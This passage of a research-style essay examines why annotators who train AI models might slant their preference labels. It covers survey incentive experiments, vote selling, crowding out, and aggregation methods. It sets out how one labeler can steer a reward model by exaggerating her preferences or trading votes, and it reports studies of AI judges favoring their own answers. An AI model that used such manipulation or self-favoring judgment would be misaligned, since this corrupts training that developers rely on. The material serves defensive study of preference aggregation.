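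People were more willing to accept a harm when it was small or unlikely. In a later experiment, 52 people considered policies with harmful side effects, such as the extinction of a species or a case of illegal racial discrimination. Some had said they would not accept any chance of a given harm. Yet these people accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single instance more than half of the time. Their willingness fell as the harm grew larger or more likely, by about as much as it did for people without protected values.

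In another experiment, participants decided whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill people or wipe out wild species. When the benefits were certain, people with protected values approved it 43% of the time if the chance of harm was one in ten million, but only 7.5% of the time if it was one in ten. Baron and Leshner consider whether people treat very small probabilities as zero. That can't be the whole explanation, since the number of instances also affected the choices. But these choices were hypothetical.

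Even if people meant their answers, accepting a tiny risk shows only that a price exists. Suppose an annotator would accept $10 to run a one-in-ten-million risk of a result she abhors. If she weighs probabilities consistently, avoiding that result for certain is worth at most $100 million to her. Her stake is finite, but a developer still might not be able to pay that much.

*Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) points out that most research on sacred values concerns low-stakes settings, and argues that people must compromise more as the stakes rise because they can't spend without limit on every cause. Annotation is a low-stakes setting for the annotator, since standing on principle over one label costs her only a few cents. She can therefore treat many more things as beyond price than she could if each refusal cost her a month's rent.

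What these values are about may matter more to a developer than whether they are infinite. Baron and Spranca theorize that protected values express rules about actions, whatever the consequences. Baron and Leshner give the example of people who say they shouldn't buy stock in a company that destroys forests, even if the purchase would not affect the forests. An annotator with a rule against endorsing racist answers might refuse to mark one as the better of two, even if hers were one label in a million. According to the stake formula, her motive to misreport shrinks as her influence shrinks. But a rule about her own actions applies in full to every label, so hiring more annotators would not weaken it.

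Such rules can also help the developer. Some annotators presumably have a rule against lying in a paid task, whatever they might gain from it.

### Paying partisans for correct answers

Enough money would probably outweigh most stakes, and researchers have measured a small part of the price of political loyalty. In American surveys, supporters of the president's party tend to report a healthier economy than its opponents do. If some respondents know their answers are inaccurate, paying them for accuracy should narrow the gap.

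Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked nationally representative samples five factual questions in 2004 and five more in 2008, on subjects such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They offered some respondents $1 per correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second, and set time limits so that people couldn't easily look up the answers. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the respondent's party, minus the percentage wrong in the opposite way. The bias was 11.5 points without payment and 6.1 with it.

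These results put an upper limit on what a flattering answer was worth to the people who gave it up. Suppose a respondent thinks her honest answer has a 60% chance of earning the $2 and the flattering one has 20%. The flattering answer would cost her 80 cents on average, so if she answers honestly instead, flattery was worth less than 80 cents to her.

Bullock, Gerber, Hill and Huber also found in 2015 that payments reduced partisan gaps, and they called this kind of misreporting "partisan cheerleading". In their model, a respondent weighs the satisfaction of supporting her party against the payment for being right. Prior and colleagues allow for a less deliberate process, in which people who don't know the answer make a convenient guess and payment leads them to think harder. In their data, incentives reduced bias among people who knew a lot about politics but made no difference among those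 who knew little.

Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information‐Seeking Behavior* (Peterson and Iyengar 2021), respondents could look for information before answering. Cheerleading inflated the gaps between the parties, but paying for accuracy did not change which sources people chose. For *Partisan reasoning in a high stakes environment*, the same researchers asked about COVID-19 in July 2020. Paying 25 cents per correct answer raised the share of correct answers by one percentage point, which was not statistically significant, and paying $1 raised it by three. Without payment, the two parties differed by 29 points on average. On other political topics, the smaller payment raised accuracy by five points and the larger one by four. The researchers conclude that most of the disagreement was sincere.

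Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024), in *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, studied claims that people had not seen before. Earlier experiments had mostly used published statistics and debunked headlines, where a partisan may already know the true answer and choose not to give it. With an unfamiliar claim, she has to form a belief on the spot, and her politics can influence that belief without her lying. Annotators usually judge answers that a model has just written, so their work is more like judging an unfamiliar claim than answering a question about the unemployment rate. Dolan (2025), in *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*, reports that partisan views of the economy after the 2024 election may have been sincere too.

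The political scientist Matthew Graham reanalyzed 44 American studies in 2026. According to PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, efforts to discourage misreporting, including payments and appeals for honesty, reduced partisan bias by about 25% on average. Payments for correct answers reduced it by about a third. The effect was no larger among strong partisans than among weak ones.

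Graham also found no convincing evidence that larger payments work better. If the remaining bias came from partisans holding out for more money, raising the payment should have led some of them to change their answers. This suggests much of the remaining bias is sincere. But the experiments that varied the payment offered at most about a dollar per answer, so they can't rule out a small group who would have changed their answers for $50.

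These results are hard to apply to annotators, mainly because a wrong answer in a survey changes no policy. A few respondents may hope to influence public opinion, but each has very little effect on it. The payments only had to outweigh the satisfaction of giving a partisan answer. An annotator can get that satisfaction and also change how a model behaves. In the threshold version of the running example, a $2 bonus might outweigh the satisfaction, but it is far smaller than a $300 stake in deployment.

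Reminders of politics may also make payments less effective. Prior and colleagues mentioned President Bush in the questions for half of their 2008 respondents. Incentives reduced bias only about half as much in that group, though the difference could be due to chance. When annotators compare two answers about abortion, the topic itself is a reminder of politics.

### What people want for a vote

A vote is a closer parallel to a label, since it has a small chance of changing a real decision. Days before the 2016 US election, the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans whether they would take money from a campaign worker to vote for a particular candidate for Congress. 12% would accept $25, 20% would accept $100 or less, and 32% would accept $1,000 or less. For a presidential candidate, only 4.5% would accept $25, but 28.5% would accept $1,000 or less.

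These answers were hypothetical and may be wrong in either direction. Selling a vote is illegal, so some people may have been unwilling to admit they would do it. Others may have said yes because they expected to be paid to vote for a candidate they already supported. Still, about two-thirds of respondents said they would turn down $1,000 for a single vote.

Their stake in the result can't easily explain this. Suppose a vote has a one-in-100,000 chance of deciding a congressional race. Someone who refuses $1,000 for her vote only because it might change the result must value that result at more than $100 million. She is much more likely to refuse because she fears getting caught or because, as with the forest company's stock, she thinks the act itself is wrong.

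Tontrup and Morton (2015), in *The Value of the Right to Vote*, offered people money to give up their right to vote in an actual election. More people refused to sell than later voted, so some turned down money for a right they didn't use. Participants were also more willing to take money to stay home than to give up the right, although they would cast no vote either way. The payment people demand evidently depends on what they think they are selling, as well as on the effect of the sale.

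An earlier experiment, *Do people care about democracy?*, measured the lowest price that people would accept for their right to vote in Germany's 1994 parliamentary election, using a procedure designed to make an honest answer the best one. In the standard procedure of this kind, the participant names her lowest price and the researcher draws an offer at random. She sells only if the offer is at least as high as her price, and she receives the offer, not the price she named. She can't gain by misstating her price, because a higher one could lose her a sale she wanted and a lower one could commit her to a sale she would regret.

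A developer could use the same procedure to find out how much payment annotators would want in exchange for giving up their influence over a model. The developer would have to convince them that their answers wouldn't affect their later pay. The results on voting suggest that the wording of the offer could change how much they ask for.

A campaign that buys a vote asks the voter to do something most people consider wrong, while a developer that rewards accuracy asks the annotator to do what she already agreed to. She therefore has less reason to find the offer insulting, and the sums that people demand for votes may overstate what a developer would have to pay for honesty. But if the trader who lost about $4 million betting on Mitt Romney was after political influence, some people will pay far more than $1,000 for a chance at it.

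### Can payment make annotators less honest?

Some people do the right thing without being paid, and money can change how they think about the choice. Economists call this crowding out. In 1993, Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss community whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. Just over half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the researchers added that the government would compensate residents. Raising the offer changed almost nobody's mind.

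Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found something similar with penalties in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a study of Israeli daycare centers that began fining parents for picking up their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled and stayed high after the centers dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service and to have stopped feeling guilty about lateness, even after the fine ended. A small deduction for inaccurate labels could have the same effect if annotators came to see it as the price of slanting a label.

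However, when Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim worked with the American Red Cross to offer potential blood donors gift cards worth $5, $10 or $15, they became more likely to donate, and the larger cards had a larger effect. Critics had long feared that payment would drive away people who gave blood out of generosity.

The survey experiments provide more direct evidence, because they measured truthfulness. If money had crowded out honesty in Prior and colleagues' surveys, the paid group should have been more biased than the group that got nothing, but it was less biased. In the 2008 survey, another group got no money, only a message saying that accurate answers were really important to the researchers. Bias was 9.9 points with neither, 3.8 with the $2 payments, and 3.4 with the message. So the payments reduced bias, but no more than the message did. Nobody received both, so the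 experiment can't show whether adding money would have weakened the message's effect.

Tontrup and Morton also paid people to vote who would otherwise have abstained. These people still took the vote seriously, learning more about the parties' positions before the election even though they could have collected the money without doing so.

The harm crowding out would do to a developer depends on the size of the annotator's stake in the model. Suppose lying bothers her as much as losing h dollars would, however large the lie. Without a bonus, she is honest if h exceeds what she can gain through the model by lying. A bonus adds a financial cost to lying, but it may also crowd out some of her aversion to lying and so reduce h.

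In the averaging version, an annotator who believes 30% can gain at most 70 cents by lying if there is no bonus. With b at $10, her best lie gains her only 2.5 cents after the loss of pay. The bonus would turn her from honest to dishonest only if it crowded out nearly all of her reluctance to lie, reducing it from more than 70 cents to less than 2.5 cents.

In the threshold version, deployment is worth $300 to her, and the lie that secures it costs her only 40 cents of her bonus. If she was honest without the bonus, her reluctance to lie must have outweighed the $300. The bonus adds 40 cents to her reasons for honesty, so it does more harm than good if it reduces that reluctance by even 50 cents. Small bonuses are therefore riskiest when one person has a lot of influence over a decision, which is also when a developer has the most reason to worry about that person's honesty.

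The Swiss residents and Israeli parents also differ from annotators because money played no part in their choice until someone introduced it. Annotators already work for pay, so a bonus changes their situation less. A bonus would be a bigger change for volunteers who rate answers for free.

### What annotators earn

Whether a developer can afford these sums depends on what it pays for the work itself. Specialists earn much more than the $15-an-hour median in the survey of American data workers. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, said in October 2025 that its contractors made over $85 an hour on average.

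Suppose an annotator at the median wage compares 20 pairs of answers an hour, earning 75 cents a pair. Prior and colleagues offered almost three times as much, $2 for a correct answer, and removed only part of the bias in the surveys. At that rate, bonuses for the 800 pairs she judges in a 40-hour week could reach $1,600, on top of a wage of $600. The 25 cents offered in the COVID-19 experiment would be easier to afford, at up to $200 a week, but it had little effect on answers about the pandemic.

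A specialist who spends an hour on each task could get a $2 bonus at almost no extra cost to the developer. But she earns $2 in less than two minutes, while the annotator on $15 an hour earns it in eight, so she may not care about the bonus.

Outweighing a large stake would take sums out of proportion to any of these wages. The $1,000 that most people refused for a vote is about 67 hours' pay at the median wage. With a hidden $300 stake, the quadratic rule requires a top payment of $120,000, which is four years' full-time pay at $15 an hour, or about 35 weeks' pay at $85.

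A more ordinary bonus of 10% would give the annotator earning $15 an hour an extra 7.5 cents per pair. Some participants in the ultimatum experiments gave up about five cents to train a fairer AI.

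## What can a developer do besides paying more?

A bonus of a few cents can keep an annotator honest if she would gain less than that by lying. Her gain is her stake multiplied by how much the lie changes the model. A developer usually can't change what annotators want, but it can change how much influence each one has by choosing how many to hire, who labels which items, and how the training method combines the labels.

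### How much one annotator counts

Early data sets gave a few people a great deal of influence. *WebGPT* (2021), a paper on an OpenAI model that answered questions by searching the web, reports that the top five of its 56 contractors supplied around half of the data. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data at one stage.

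Some newer data sets spread the work across many more people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes Community Alignment, a set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in five countries. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,400 annotators to judge about 40,000 pairs of answers. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a data set about how AI agents handle personal information, limited each of its 599 annotators to six items.

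The last column of the table shows what an annotator with a $1,000 stake would gain by switching all her labels from one side to the other, if the model's behavior changed in proportion to the labels.

| Data set | Annotator | Share of the labels | Gain with a $1,000 stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Average of the top five | 10% | $100 |
| Anthropic's early data | Average of the top 20 | 4% | $40 |
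| PrivacyAlign | Each annotator | 0.17% | $1.67 |
| Community Alignment | Median annotator | 0.029% | 29 cents |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Average annotator | 0.016% | 16 cents |

Averages and medians can hide a few very active people, especially where volunteers do the rating. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a website where people vote on AI-generated 3D objects. The median user cast eight votes, but 3.7% of the 8,096 users, or about 300 people, cast more than 50 each. The paper concludes that no small group dominates, but its published figures are consistent with those 300 people casting anywhere from an eighth of the votes to more than half.

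An annotator can also have far more influence over one subject than over the data as a whole. Anthropic's workers chose what to talk about, so someone who cared about immigration could have raised it in every conversation. Only one person judged each prompt, so nobody else's label on the same pair of answers would have offset that person's.

A developer can estimate each label's influence on the reward model directly instead of counting labels. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) does this with influence functions, which estimate how the reward model's performance would change if one label counted for slightly more or less. In the paper's experiments, this method detected labelers' biases. But the developer has to measure performance against labels it trusts, and it may have none for contested political answers.

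### How one labeler can outweigh a hundred

Some methods for training models on people's diverse preferences estimate how strongly each labeler values various features of an answer, then add up the estimates, instead of counting every label equally. Kleine Buening and colleagues show how a labeler can exploit this approach.

Suppose one labeler cares only about brevity and another only about warmth. Answer A scores 1/2 on both features, while answer B scores 3/4 on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both labelers are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B only 3/4, so the model learns to give A. Now suppose the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as the second likes it. Their views of warmth cancel out, so A is worth only 1/2 while B is still worth 3/4, and the model learns to give B. The first labeler gains 1/4 and the second loses 1/2.

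A method that trains the model for whoever is worst off has a similar weakness. In the researchers' example, a labeler pretends that A is worth nothing to her, so the method switches to B to help her.

In the worst case, a single labeler can ruin the result. Suppose 100 labelers each value A at $1 and B at nothing, while another labeler values B at a few cents more than A. She pretends to care enormously about a feature that only B has and that nobody, including her, values. If her claimed preference outweighs everyone else's combined, the model learns to give B, and the other labelers lose $100 in total value while she gains a few cents.

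Although the labeler only picks between pairs of answers and gives no scores, she can still exaggerate her preference by always choosing the answer with more of the feature, because the Bradley-Terry formula treats consistency as strength. The method limits how strong a preference can be, but in this example the other labelers' honest preferences are far below that limit. A developer could prevent this particular attack by scaling everyone's preferences to the same size.

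### What full protection costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, with k labelers, any strategyproof training method can produce a model only 1/k as good for them as the best possible one. Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite among many possible behaviors, and all like one compromise almost as much as their favorites. If each labeler values their favorite at 1, the compromise is worth almost 10 to the group, while any one labeler's favorite is worth about 1.

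No strategyproof method can reliably find the compromise. The proof relies on the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem about voting and its extension to rules that use chance. With three or more options, a voting rule that nobody can game must follow one voter's ranking, choose between two options fixed in advance, or pick at random among rules of these kinds. Following one labeler gives the group a tenth of what it could have had. Fixing two options in advance is even worse if nobody likes either.

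### Taking the median

The researchers avoid this limit by assuming that the developer can adjust each feature of the model independently of the others. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. From each labeler's comparisons, estimate how much weight she puts on each feature.
2. Work out a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each feature, find the median weight across labelers. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
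4. Score every candidate model under the least favorable medians in that range, and choose the model with the best score.

Suppose five labelers put weights of −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4 on how often the model takes sides. The median is 1, so a model trained to follow the median takes sides. If the labeler at 4 claims 400, the median is still 1, although the average rises from 0.6 to 79.8. The labeler at −3 can change the median only by claiming a weight above 1, which would move it further from what she wants.

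If the developer knew each labeler's reported weights exactly, honesty would always be her best choice. It has to estimate them from noisy comparisons, however, and estimation errors can give her small opportunities to gain by lying. Apart from constants and logarithms, the most she can gain is

coverage × √(number of features / comparisons per labeler)

where coverage is a number that is smaller when her comparisons tell the developer more about the whole range of models it might choose. Four times as many comparisons would halve the most she can gain.

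Apart from similar factors, the model falls short of the best one by at most

√(features / labelers) + labelers × √(features / comparisons per labeler)

The first term reflects the difference between the median and the average, and it shrinks as labelers join. The second grows as they join, unless each labeler also judges more pairs. To keep it constant when the number of labelers doubles, each has to judge four times as many pairs, so the developer needs eight times as many labels in total. A cap like PrivacyAlign's six items per person, which limits influence in ordinary training, would make this algorithm's guarantee nearly useless.

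The median also ignores how strongly people feel. If 60 labelers put a weight of 1 on a behavior and 40 put −10 on it, the average is −3.4 but the median is 1, so the majority's preference prevails. Those 40 people may be sincere, but the algorithm can't distinguish strong preferences from exaggerated ones, so it limits the effect of exaggeration by disregarding the strength of both. The error bounds assume that extreme preferences are rare and that the median is close to the average, which may not hold for abortion or immigration.

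The guarantee covers one labeler acting alone, but groups can trade votes when several behaviors are being decided. Suppose each of three labelers values her own favorite behavior at $3 and would pay $2 to avoid each of the other two labelers' favorites. If all three vote honestly, each behavior loses two to one. If two of them agree to support each other's favorites, both of those behaviors pass two to one. Each of the two gains $1, and the third loses $4.

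### Is ordinary training safer?

Ordinary training pools the labels and ignores who gave them. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that a model trained this way has the same effect on people's welfare, on average, as picking a labeler at random for each question and giving the answer she would have chosen.

This makes ordinary training strategyproof if labelers always choose the answer they prefer. A labeler has only one vote on each pair, and voting for the answer she likes less can only hurt her. If honest labelers' choices are somewhat random, as Kleine Buening and colleagues assume, she can still gain by choosing more consistently than her real preference warrants. The result also requires that the model's users ask questions much like those in the training data, and that people's preferences are a weighted sum of known features.

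This is reassuring for a developer that wants to know what annotators prefer, but it doesn't help one that asks which of two answers is more accurate. An annotator with a stake in the model does best by voting for the answer she wants it to give, even if she believes the other is more accurate.

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider choices between two answers at a time. Labelers may have other reasons to misreport their preferences when a model has to find the best of many answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) cites research by Siththaranjan and colleagues showing that ordinary training can act like the Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points for the options it beats. Under that rule, a labeler whose favorite has one strong rival can help her favorite by claiming that the rival is worse than a poor third answer.

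The lottery protects minorities with strong preferences no better than the median does. When a few people care intensely about something and nearly everyone else mildly prefers the opposite, the majority usually wins, and the loss to the group can be almost total. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and self-driving car dilemmas, but some of the 2,387 annotators in the chatbot data would have been better off with a model that chose at random.

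A developer could guarantee everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it. But this would presumably tempt labelers to exaggerate how badly off they are, as training for the worst-off person does.

### Paying in influence

Hao and Duan propose to reward accurate labelers with more influence instead of money. In each round, a labeler reports a probability that the first of two answers is the better one. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of the reports, releases it, and learns from customers' experience which answer really was better. It then updates each labeler's weight:

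new weight = old weight × [1 − α × average of (report − outcome)²]

The outcome is 1 if the first answer was better and 0 if not, and α sets how fast weights fall. All weights fall, but those of accurate labelers fall more slowly. With 100 labelers and 100 rounds, the recommended α is about 0.2. At that rate, a labeler whose squared error averages 0.10 loses 2% of her weight per round, while one who always reports 50% has a squared error of 0.25 and loses 5%. After 100 rounds, the first has more than 20 times as much weight as the second.

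This is the quadratic rule with influence as the reward instead of money, so a labeler who wants as much weight as possible should report exactly what she believes. Hao and Duan also proved that, in the long run, the developer does nearly as well as if it had known from the start which labeler was the most accurate. Its extra error per round shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, while with a plain average or a median it may never disappear.

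The honesty result assumes that labelers want weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about the model, and such people have a reason to give up some weight to influence it. In Hao and Duan's simulations, each round has 50 pairs. With an α of 0.2, a labeler who exaggerates by 0.5 on the one pair she cares about loses about 0.1% of her weight. In the last round, even that loss doesn't matter to her, because her weight has no further use. The method may also make her more dangerous, because it concentrates influence on whoever has been most accurate so far.

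The developer also needs to find out the right answer eventually. In the simulations, a computer generated the annotators' opinions and the right answers at random. Hao and Duan's 2026 extension, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, uses the example of drivers who report whether a road is congested. Sensors in the pavement can later check these reports, but Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. If the developer used customers' majority preference as the right answer, annotators who honestly reported an unpopular view would gradually lose their weight.

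### More people, assigned at random

Hiring more annotators is the simplest way to reduce each one's influence. It protects well against a lone manipulator, and people also seem less willing to give up pay to shape an AI when others are training it too. But if every new annotator has the same stake in the model, it ends up just as slanted for the same budget. One person can also open several accounts to get around a cap on each annotator's influence.

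A cap also makes slanted labels harder to detect, because six labels are too few to distinguish a slant from bad luck. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimated each annotator's reliability in two data sets and found that the lowest scores in one of them came mostly from people who had labeled very few items.

Random assignment keeps annotators with strong views from choosing the items they care about, and it makes coordination harder. Suppose 10% of the annotators have secretly agreed to favor one side, and three people label each item. If the developer assigns items at random, the group has a majority on fewer than 3% of them. If annotators choose their own items, the group can get a majority on every item about its subject.

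Random assignment fails when annotators can skip items freely, since people without strong views may skip the controversial ones. It is also less effective for specialized work, because a small pool of experts is more likely to share a stake in their field. Wang and colleagues, for example, required relevant degrees for science questions and work experience for programming.

### Keeping annotators in the dark

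The consent experiment by Treiman and colleagues suggests that an annotator who doesn't know what her labels are for has less reason to slant them. A developer could avoid mentioning the model's purpose, or mix contested items with routine ones. But anyone who rates chatbot answers for a living can guess what the ratings are used for, and she may overestimate her influence on the model.

Secrecy can also make honest labels worse. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) argues that labels depend on what people think the AI can do. For example, a labeler might prefer that a robot take a narrow shortcut if she thinks it is skillful, but a wide detour if she thinks it is clumsy. In the paper's experiment, a single video of the AI's behavior significantly changed people's preferences. The paper recommends telling labelers about the AI's limits and even showing them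 how their preferences affect its training. Showing them this effect would also let a manipulator see how well her labels were steering the model.

Developers can withhold details that would help someone plan a lie, such as which items are contested or how many other annotators are labeling them. This is safer than hiding the project's purpose altogether, which means recruiting people who might have refused to join and may retaliate if they find out.

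### Choosing who labels

A developer wouldn't need to worry about annotators' motives if it could hire only people with no stake in the model. It can avoid financial stakes, for example by not asking red-teamers to judge a model whose release would bring them a contract. To avoid political stakes, it would have to ask applicants about their views, and some people lie to get work. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper cites evidence that a substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers give false answers to screening questions to qualify for better-paid tasks.

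People who don't care about a subject may also know less about it. A developer that wants a factual judgment might accept this or train the annotators. But if it wants the model to reflect what the public thinks about abortion, excluding everyone with strong feelings would leave out part of that public.

The developer could instead hire equal numbers from opposing sides and let their exaggerations cancel. Community Alignment includes a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of its five countries, but this doesn't guarantee political balance. Even a pool balanced by party would be biased if one side cared more. In the averaging version of the running example, suppose b is $10, 500 people have $1,000 stakes in one direction, and 500 have $500 stakes in the other. The first group exaggerates by 0.05 and the second by 0.025, so the average is off by 0.0125. This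 is a quarter of the error if everyone had a $1,000 stake in the same direction, so even a rough balance helps a lot.

Balancing the pool can't help when nearly all annotators share a stake. For example, many worry that AI will take people's jobs, and a developer would struggle to find an equal number who hope it will. An even split also misrepresents the public if 70% of people hold one view, because it gives the other 30% extra influence. The developer then has to correct for this when it combines the labels.

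### Throwing out labels that disagree

Developers often remove labels that look like mistakes. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2 points. They reasoned that these pairs were too subjective or that annotators had missed something important.

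This filter works against one dishonest annotator in a group of five, because it removes her rating. But if three annotators sincerely prefer the first answer and two prefer the second, it removes the two ratings as well. If the three are coordinating, the filter removes the honest labels and keeps the false ones. When only three people rate an item, one of them can get it dropped by giving an extreme rating. Any annotator can also mark both answers as invalid, which removes the item but doesn't reverse the others' verdict.

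Disagreement is too common to be caused mostly by a few bad annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a data set in which four people judged each pair of answers, and found that they disagreed about which answer was better in about 39% of pairs, after excluding those where everyone's preference was weak or absent.

Developers can also filter by annotator instead of by label. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing chatbot users answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and keeping labels only from users who favor the stronger one often enough to seem attentive. This could exclude users who sincerely dislike the stronger model's politics, and a manipulator could pass the test as easily as one based on golden questions.

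### Handing the job to AI

A developer can also replace annotators with an AI model that compares the answers, often by following written principles. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The developer then has no bonus to pay, and an individual annotator's stake in the trained model no longer matters.

AI raters are common, though they haven't replaced people. In 2025, Wang and colleagues compared nine general-purpose preference data sets and found that five used human annotators, two used OpenAI's GPT-4, and two combined human and AI labels. They also noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method in which AI does much of the labeling, guided by a smaller set of human labels.

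*TaP* (2025) reports that AI raters agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, considerably more often than people agreed with one another, and agreed with people on roughly 80 to 90%. Such high agreement means that AI raters tend to make the same mistakes, so adding a second AI rater dilutes a slant much less than adding a second person with independent views.

Some AI raters also favor their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) cautions that many earlier studies overstated this, since a model that writes better answers is right to prefer them. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how a model ranks its own answer with how other models rank the same answer.

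*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favored their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest bias for its own answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against its own. It is therefore hard to guess which way a model is biased without testing it. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) studied raters that handle images as well as text. All of them favored their own answers to some degree, and models built on the same base often favored one another, so using a rater built on the same base as the model being rated may not remove the bias.

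Written criteria don't remove self-preference either. It persisted in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), where models checked answers against detailed lists of requirements. On programming tasks, it was strongest when a model recognized an answer as its own. A developer may also miss the bias if it tests the result with the same AI. Wang and colleagues point out that a popular test of reward models used GPT-4 to decide some of the correct answers, which favored reward models trained on GPT-4's labels.

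### Who gains the influence

Replacing annotators with AI moves their influence to other people. A developer that uses another company's model as its rater takes on whatever preferences that company trained into it, including those of the company's own annotators. When a small set of human labels guides the AI, the people who wrote those labels gain influence. If 20 people supply them, each has about a twentieth of the influence over everything the AI labels.

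Most of the influence probably goes to the developer's staff, who choose the rating model and write its principles. The principles leave room for interpretation, particularly when two conflict. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) therefore treats language models and reward models as annotators too, and compares their choices with people's.

Staff already had a good deal of influence through the answers they asked annotators to compare. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. The models' English answers leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, a set of four answers from one model contained none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasized economic and physical security. An annotator shown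 such a set couldn't vote for the missing kind of answer. Asking the model for four answers with diverse values raised the share of sets with a traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

Outsiders can rarely tell from a label why someone chose it, but they can read and criticize written principles if the company publishes them. The employees who write those principles also have stakes, though, since they may own shares in the company or hold strong political views. Changing one sentence of the rater's instructions can affect every label. An employee with a $1,000 stake and that much control could gain up to $1,000, compared with 29 cents for the median annotator of Community Alignment.
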